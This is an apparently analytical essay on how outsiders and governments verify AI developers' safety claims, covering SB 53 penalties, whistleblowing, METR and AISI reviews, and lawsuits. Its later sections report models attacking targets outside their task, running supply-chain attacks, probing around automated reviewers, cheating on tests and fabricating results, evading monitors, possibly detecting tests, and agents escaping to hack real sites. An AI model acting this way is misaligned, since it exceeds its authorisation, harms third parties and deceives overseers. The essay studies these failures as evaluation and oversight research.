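The Midas Project also asked whether Google had published new evaluations for the updated "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, released on February 12, 2026. It asked because Google promises in its framework to do new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

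A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that Google had been pointing users to an evaluation of its predecessor for seven days.

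That inference is plausible, but Gallagher does not report that Google confirmed it. There is also little reason to think the questions led Google to publish the model card, since it would probably have published one with Gemini 3.1 Pro anyway. The Midas Project did get Google to mention the further evaluations, but readers must still trust Google's statement that those unpublished tests went well.

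Readers had a clearer effect on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, defined one danger level partly by whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic (2026), readers noted that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers.

Doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress. If half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from increases in computing power, doubling the researchers' productivity would make progress only 1.5 times as fast. A model could therefore reach the danger level under one reading of the policy but not the other. On April 2, about five weeks after publishing version 3.0, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. In response to readers, it also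 clarified that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it to.

These were real corrections, and a future auditor would find the definition easier to apply. But Anthropic said that neither significantly changed the policy's substance. The company had little reason to resist them, because clearer wording did not delay a model or require another test.

It is often hard to tell who prompted a correction. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 several times in the weeks after publication. One edit restored the word "frontier" to a commitment that the company had misquoted from an earlier card, and another changed a score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The changelog entries for these edits do not credit anyone, so outside readers may or may not have prompted them.

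Criticism has had less effect when heeding it would have meant holding back a product. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor drew considerable scrutiny, including from Senator Chris Van Hollen, who called for a risk assessment. OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitoring.

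Critics may also have no chance to object before customers start using a model, because SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report at the moment of deployment. By then, withdrawing the model costs the company much more than delaying its release would have.

### Errors that need access to the model

Careful readers can see that a conclusion lacks support but may still be unable to tell whether it is wrong. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually did not explain why a model's results, which often looked strong, indicated that it was safe, especially in biology and cybersecurity. It also argued that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were, but that the companies had not shared enough information for an outsider to tell by how much.

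Outsiders can test a released product themselves. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, using categories of harm from a Canadian bill. The testers tried 420 times to obtain harmful content, each time over several turns of conversation, and fully succeeded in 145 attempts (about 35%). They tested the consumer websites separately from the application programming interfaces (APIs) that software developers use, because a company can protect the two differently.

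The audit covered online harms, not catastrophic risks, but outsiders could use the same method to test safeguards against biological misuse. If biologists got Alder 4 to explain a dangerous procedure through its public website, Alder could not credibly claim that its safeguards always blocked such requests. They would learn much less from failing, because a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

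Public access also comes too late to inform a release decision, and it leaves out models that a company uses only internally. A developer may have changed the product since it wrote its report, so if outsiders get a different score, that does not prove the original was false. Outsiders cannot check claims about chain-of-thought monitoring if the developer withholds the model's raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold it, such as the risk that competitors will use it to train their own models.

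Researchers who test safeguards also take a legal risk. AI companies' terms of use commonly prohibit attempts to get around safeguards, which a realistic test requires. A company could suspend the researcher's account or, in a serious dispute, bring a legal claim. The law can also rule out some tests. For example, the Centre's testers left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status.

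One remedy is a "safe harbor", a rule that protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments and developers create targeted safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. Researchers and auditors would be protected only if they followed established best practices, so that nobody could excuse a real attack by calling it research. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible for harm.

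SB 53's whistleblower protections cover certain employees, but not an outsider who breaks a company's terms to expose a danger. A safe harbor for outside researchers would make more of them willing to test released models, but it would not by itself give them a version without safeguards or access to a model before release.

### Errors that need internal records

Companies sometimes disclose errors that no outsider could have found. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that there was a low risk it had substantially underestimated its models. Readers depended on the company to notice the problem and to decide how much it mattered.

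METR's review of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a reviewer can find with access to more than the public text. In one section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to measure the model's limits, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

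Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." An attentive reader could already have doubted this, because the sample was small and Anthropic disclosed in its system card that five of the employees first gave a different answer. The company followed up with them and said that they had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

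METR learned in correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) criticised the company for counting the missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

The survey form had a more serious weakness. As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains, the lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result could not have supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

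METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own evaluations of the model and on the lack of credible reports that anyone had used the model to automate a whole field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR then wrote a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey. The criticism seems likely to have improved the document, but it could not have affected the release, because the model had been on the market for about three months when METR published.

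METR got access under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could ask for redactions or veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if the review never appeared. But a developer that can block publication still has power over what the public learns. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact only sensitive information.

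Other reviews followed a similar pattern. METR (2025) examined a pilot version of Anthropic's risk report and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, which led both sides to revise their documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but warned that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised that it was being tested. It also said its confidence rested partly on several weeks of public use without major incidents.

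METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had received before. The companies took part voluntarily. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessors still work from public information and public products, which rarely show whether a developer has softened or withheld a bad result.

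Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report using only the public text and found weaknesses in its reasoning, including places where Anthropic conceded an objection but left its conclusion unchanged. He also doubted Anthropic's assurance that monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. Anthropic had discovered only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI, that models under test had unintended internet access and had hacked real websites.

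Mowshowitz wrote that many of the report's claims were hard for an outsider to evaluate. He reached a moderately favourable verdict on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". An auditor with access to the records would test that assumption. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, to request an external review of a risk report. The Trust did not request one for the August report.

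## Penalties for false safety statements as a form of verification

Readers could worry less about what a developer has left out of a safety report if the penalty for misleading them were heavy enough. Tax authorities accept most returns without examining them, partly because people who lie risk a fine or prison. By the same reasoning, a state that can punish a developer for a false safety report does not have to test every model before release. It can wait until it has a reason to doubt a report, because the threat of punishment gives the developer a reason to tell the truth.

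But tax authorities also audit some returns and receive separate figures from employers and banks, so a person who hides a salary runs a real risk of being caught. A penalty can replace an advance check only if the state has a good chance of catching a lie and being caught would hurt the developer more than lying helped it.

### What SB 53 prohibits

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their own frameworks. The text, which AGORA reproduces, does not limit either ban to published documents, so on a plain reading both also cover interviews, blog posts and the confidential summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services.

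The word "misleading" matters because a developer can deceive readers without publishing a false number. If Alder ran its virology test thirty times and published the ten lowest scores as its results, each score would be accurate, but the state could still argue that readers would think those were the only runs.

The law makes an exception for a developer that spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds for what it said. A developer must meet both conditions, so sincere belief in a careless test is not enough. Courts could therefore consider how good a test was. If other developers routinely let their models search the web during biological tests, Alder might struggle to show that it had reasonable grounds for a reassuring conclusion based on a test without web search. But if most of the industry made the same mistake, Alder would probably escape a penalty even though its report had misled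 readers.

SB 53 penalizes only large frontier developers, by up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The bill's ceiling was $10 million until September 2025, when lawmakers lowered it along with making other concessions that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to opposition concerns. A frontier developer with less revenue also breaks the law if it lies about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for it.

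Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. National Law Review notes that the law gives private parties no right to sue over a violation. A customer or campaign group that finds a false statement can complain to the Attorney General, who may decide to do nothing.

### Other laws against false statements

From January 2027, New York's Attorney General will be able to sue large developers under the RAISE Act for making false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a developer that repeatedly misled the public would face a higher maximum than in California.

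Older laws against deceiving the public also apply to AI companies. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal ban on deceptive ones. The Californian law usually caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each customer who received a misleading claim as a separate violation. The maximum penalty for 400 violations would equal the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A court can also order the company to change its conduct. SB 53 is better suited to a technical claim deep in a system card, because the state must show that the claim was materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, but not that it harmed anyone.

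Under securities fraud law, people who had bought Alder's shares could sue if the company hid a dangerous test result and the shares fell when the truth came out. They would generally have to show that Alder knowingly or recklessly misled them about something material, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money because of it. This is harder to prove than a violation of SB 53, which does not excuse careless statements. But damages reflect investors' losses, so they could reach billions of dollars for a very valuable company.

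Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models for violations that include giving incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When lying would still pay

Let *G* be what a developer gains from a false statement, *p* the chance that the state detects and punishes it, and *F* the fine. A developer that cares only about money will tell the truth if:

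*G* < *p* × *F*

The SB 53 penalty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of these companies. Suppose that a new model would raise the smallest company's revenue by 10%, and that an honest report would delay the release by 30 days for more tests. By lying, the company would gain about $4.1 million in sales, so a single $1 million fine could not deter it even if the state detected every lie. With the original ceiling of $10 million, a 41% chance of the maximum fine would have been enough to deter it.

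The leading developers earn far more than the threshold. If Alder earned $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, and Alder 4 would also raise its revenue by 10%, avoiding the same delay would be worth $300 million.

| | Developer with revenue of $500 million | Alder, with revenue of $36.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from avoiding a 30-day delay | $4.1 million | $300 million |
| Chance of punishment needed to deter one lie, if the fine is $1 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
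| Chance needed if the fine is $10 million | 41% | No chance is high enough |
| Total loss on discovery needed to deter a lie, if the chance is 10% | $41 million | $3 billion |

These figures probably overstate the gain, because serving customers costs money and some of them would buy the model a month later anyway. But even a tenth of that gain would be 30 times the maximum fine. Repeating the false claim in a system card, a blog post and a report to the state might count as several violations, though SB 53 does not specify how to count them. At the full estimated gain and a 10% chance of punishment, lying would be profitable unless the punishment added up to about 3,000 maximum fines.

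Making a company give up its profits from a lie is not enough to deter lying either. If Alder had to return the whole $300 million and pay a $1 million fine, it would lose $301 million if the state caught it. Lying would still be profitable unless the chance of punishment was above 99.7%. If that chance is 10%, the loss has to be ten times the gain to deter the lie. The EU's maximum fine for Alder would be about $1.1 billion, which would be enough if the chance of punishment were at least 27%.

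Alder could also lose customers, employees and investors. If *L* is the value of those losses, the condition becomes:

*G* < *p* × (*F* + *L*)

If investors valued Alder at $600 billion, a 0.5% fall in its value would cost them $3 billion, enough to deter the lie if the chance of discovery were 10%. Damage to a company's reputation could therefore matter much more than the fine, but the size of that damage is uncertain. Customers who depend on the best coding model may keep using it after a scandal about biological tests, and some investors may not mind a lie that brought a product to market sooner. The studies of share prices after the first Toxics Release Inventory data also had conflicting results on whether investors punished polluters.

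The calculation assumes that a company weighs the gain from lying against the expected penalty, but most companies are not run that way. Lawyers usually advise against any statement they know to be illegal, whatever the fine, and an employee may refuse to write one. SB 53 may therefore prevent more lies than the size of its penalty suggests. It is least likely to deter companies whose leaders are willing to break the law, which are the companies that most need checking.

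### Why detection depends on whistleblowers

The state has no routine access to a developer's test logs, and outside readers can find only the errors that public evidence reveals. The chance of detecting a hidden test result therefore depends mainly on whether an employee reports it.

Suppose ten people at Alder know about the twenty missing runs, and each has a 5% chance of telling the Attorney General. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the state can prove half of such cases, the overall chance of punishment is 20%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 5%, and the loss needed to deter Alder rises from $1.5 billion to more than $6 billion. In practice colleagues influence one another, so a team that trusts its managers may have no whistleblower.

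Under SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against covered safety staff for whistleblowing, or use a contract to stop them from going to the Attorney General. A covered employee who sees a misleading test report needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, and does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

The rules on evidence favour the employee. Someone who sues over a dismissal must show that their report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary protection while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal.

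Large developers must also give employees who use their internal reporting systems monthly updates on the company's response. They must show the reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter, withholding each report from anyone it accuses. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that they did not know about a problem, which could matter when a court decides whether a false statement was made in good faith.

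The financial protection is weaker. *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (Regulatory Oversight, 2025) describes an employee's relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, but this understates the relief available if other laws apply. SB 53 lets employees combine its remedies with those in existing law, and California already protects workers who report legal violations. However, SB 53 offers no reward, whereas under federal securities law a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in a case with sanctions above $1 million. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career.

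From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests. Until the first annual report appears, outsiders cannot tell whether employees are using the system.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A watchdog made the first public accusation under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier AI framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity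 risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI might have violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when needed.

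OpenAI denied breaking the law and said that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company wrote that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It agreed that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

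OpenAI then argued that the model did not have long-range autonomy, so the safeguards were not required. It based this claim on proxy evaluations, which test related abilities, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was still developing better tests.

Critics disputed both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This record is a good reason to want more than the company's own judgement, although it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range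 autonomy, because the best model on a benchmark can still fall short of a danger threshold.

The timing also weakens OpenAI's position. OpenAI disclosed its narrower interpretation in the document that accompanied the release it was justifying. If it had published the interpretation months earlier, readers could have objected before the company had a product to defend.

A court would have to consider separately whether OpenAI failed to comply with its framework and whether it falsely claimed to have complied, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not failures to comply. If a judge decided that the framework plainly required the safeguards, OpenAI could be liable for not using them even if it had sincerely misread the framework. Its statement that it had complied might still be lawful if the misreading was reasonable. If the judge accepted OpenAI's interpretation,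 the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The state could not settle that by reading the system card, and would need OpenAI's records and probably its own expert evaluation of the model.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, it had announced no finding for or against OpenAI in this dispute, and no fine under SB 53 against any developer had become public. The dispute shows that a published framework can help outsiders identify a possible violation without a whistleblower, but these outsiders could not make the state act or find out whether it had tried to.

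### Government action over misleading safety claims

California did sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but over different claims. The lawsuit followed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that the company monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack.

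The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. This response addresses the claim that OpenAI is careless now better than the claim that its earlier assurances were false. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

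The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state could still use a violation of SB 53 to support its case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices. But the older laws have some advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, while California also wants court orders and the profits from the alleged misconduct. To prove a violation of SB 53, the state would also have to connect statements about secure testing to the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

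California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count many more if it treated each misleading statement to the public as a separate violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter much more than the penalties.

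The investigation shows how verification after the event works. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the office announced a formal inquiry in September and sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the start of October. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, which no informal auditor can issue. The state obtained OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents, more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

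Even then, the state did not get all the information it wanted. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents in detail. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Attorney General's office was still asking anyone with relevant information to contact it. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, OpenAI was weakening the main source of evidence for this kind of enforcement.

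Other states had reacted to the attack much sooner. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter in which 15 attorneys general wrote that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The letter does not identify a particular safety claim as false. It is useful for verification mainly because the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence, including material about its public statements on the attack and any internal concerns about the safety of its tests. These records could later show what the company knew when it reassured the public. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

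Florida's lawsuit concerns safety claims more directly, but not catastrophic risk. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The alleged harms include self-harm, violence and addiction. If Florida wins, other states will have a precedent for punishing false reassurance about AI. But proving harm to people who used a chatbot would still be easier than proving that a biological test was misleading when nobody has been hurt.

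### Whether liability rewards vagueness and silence

A penalty for false statements may encourage developers to say less. If a company says nothing about biological weapons, nobody can accuse it of making a false statement about them. If it must say something, a vague claim is safer than a precise one. Alder's possible statements differ greatly in what the state would need to prove them false or misleading:

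| Alder's statement | What the state would need |
|---|---|
| "Alder 4 averaged 44% over ten runs." | The test logs, which would show the other twenty runs |
| "We followed our framework." | The framework and internal records, with promises specific enough to compare with them |
| "Alder 4 does not give novices meaningful help with biological weapons." | A stronger test, a defensible meaning of "meaningful", and evidence that Alder's conclusion was unreasonable |
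| "We take biological risk seriously." | Evidence of almost complete neglect |

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports the objection, because OpenAI defended itself partly by citing the ambiguity of its own framework. xAI's removal of its numerical limit on dishonesty is also consistent with the objection, although the company may have had other reasons. Frank disclosures can also help a plaintiff. NPR reports that California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures for its lawsuit, so other companies' lawyers may now advise them to reveal less about their failures.

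SB 53 punishes false statements, but it also requires large developers to publish a framework and a transparency report for each new model, so they cannot avoid the subject of safety. Failing to publish a compliant document carries the same maximum penalty as lying in one. Developers should also face little risk of penalties for honest warnings, because the good-faith exception protects reasonable statements that later turn out to be wrong.

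This reply works well against complete silence but not against vagueness, because a short, general summary may be enough to comply. It also does not help with voluntary statements, so a developer may answer fewer questions from journalists or stop its researchers from blogging about their worries. The good-faith exception should reassure them, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer that they say nothing, since proving good faith takes time and money even when the company wins.

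Liability also gives a developer little reason to revisit a reassuring statement. Suppose outside biologists test Alder 4 three months after release and it scores 58%. SB 53 prohibits Alder from making a misleading statement, but does not expressly require it to correct one that was reasonable when published. Alder would risk liability if it repeated the claim in a new interview, but a court would have to decide whether leaving the old report online counted as making the statement again.

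More specific publication duties would give developers less to gain from being vague. If SB 53 required developers to state how many times they ran each test, Alder could no longer leave the number out. It would have to report thirty runs or lie, and its own logs could be used to prove the lie.

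## What external testing has found that developers' reports had not

Penalties for false statements cannot prevent honest mistakes, and they deter lying only if someone can discover the lie. For a few AI models released in 2026, readers can compare the developer's account with what an outside tester found on the same question. The best comparisons involve OpenAI, which gave access to METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. OpenAI agreed to this testing, so the comparisons may not apply to developers that refuse it.

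### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its task

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope".

One of OpenAI's tests used some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI also planted an easier target in the surrounding test system, and the models had no permission to attack that target. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

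Before the release, AISI also examined the same question by giving GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges. In these, earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network, so GPT-6 Astra could not reach a real system. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the target uses. GPT-6 Astra targeted software outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%.

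OpenAI printed this finding in its system card, but the card opens with a list of the seven most important points about the model's safety, and none of them mentions it. The card also omits GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the same test. AISI published that comparison on September 28, 25 days after the release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the older GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI's two rates for GPT-6 Astra presumably come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting, so they do not mean that the model got worse.

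| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked a planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: looked for a way around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase in a simulated workplace, without instructions on when to ask permission | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| AISI: completed a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

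Both sets of results could be right, because GPT-6 Astra may respect most restrictions better than its predecessor but be worse at resisting this particular temptation. OpenAI said it had not built training tasks to match its planted-target test, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks. Six days after the release, it revised the card to stress that finding no failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and AISI's result shows why that caution was needed.

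AISI's evidence has weaknesses too. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only after working out that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, this behaviour fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. OpenAI's customers could therefore reduce the risk by writing clearer instructions, something the planted-target test would not have shown them.

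### GPT-5.6 Sol and the measurement that failed

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the same day OpenAI released its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. But the model kept exploiting flaws in the tests or using forbidden methods instead of solving the tasks, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

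Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if the tester counts it as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the tester discards the four cheating attempts. The model's time horizon is therefore shorter than, longer than or equal to the length of these tasks, depending on the rule.

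| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

OpenAI acknowledged in its system card "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as R&D World reported. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and said this made the model's ability hard to measure. AISI found similar behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Because two testers found the same problem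 using different tasks, it is unlikely that one badly designed test was to blame.

METR, an outside organisation, had no usable measurement of its own but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR was also reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed and reported the bad behaviour, so METR thought OpenAI would probably catch something worse, and it praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI was not running the monitoring that it later said would probably have caught them. METR had relied on what OpenAI shared about its monitoring and did not warn of this gap in its report.

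Later evidence gave more support to another of METR's warnings, which was that it might become *more* concerned if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of its tests and was also better at evading monitors when told to. METR had said this combination would be hard to interpret, though it does not prove that the model was hiding anything. According to METR, ordinary tests before release could not settle the matter, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

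### Tests that confirmed the developer's account

On other questions, AISI largely agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model had become much better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, which makes that text less useful for monitoring. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran its own test and also found a large increase, from 48% to 93%.

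AISI also found that, without writing out any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI published all of these results in its card. In this case, the external test mainly gave readers a reason to believe OpenAI's unflattering assessment of its own model.

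The same was true of hacking ability. OpenAI had classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in its framework. On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a protected part of a simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for the newer model. AISI had expected the network to resist AI models for much longer.

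GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks when AISI published its result, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stronger safeguards. That is a fair point about the risk of misuse, but the result still came too late to help customers decide whether to adopt the model at launch.

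OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a clearer example of outsiders finding something that a developer had missed. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. CAISI first thought that attackers could not use them, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. An expert who had read only OpenAI's own test results could not have discovered this.

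### Incidents in which models reached real systems

In 2026, models attacked real organisations several times during safety tests. Developers had a commercial reason to keep quiet about these incidents, so the incidents test how open companies are when something goes wrong.

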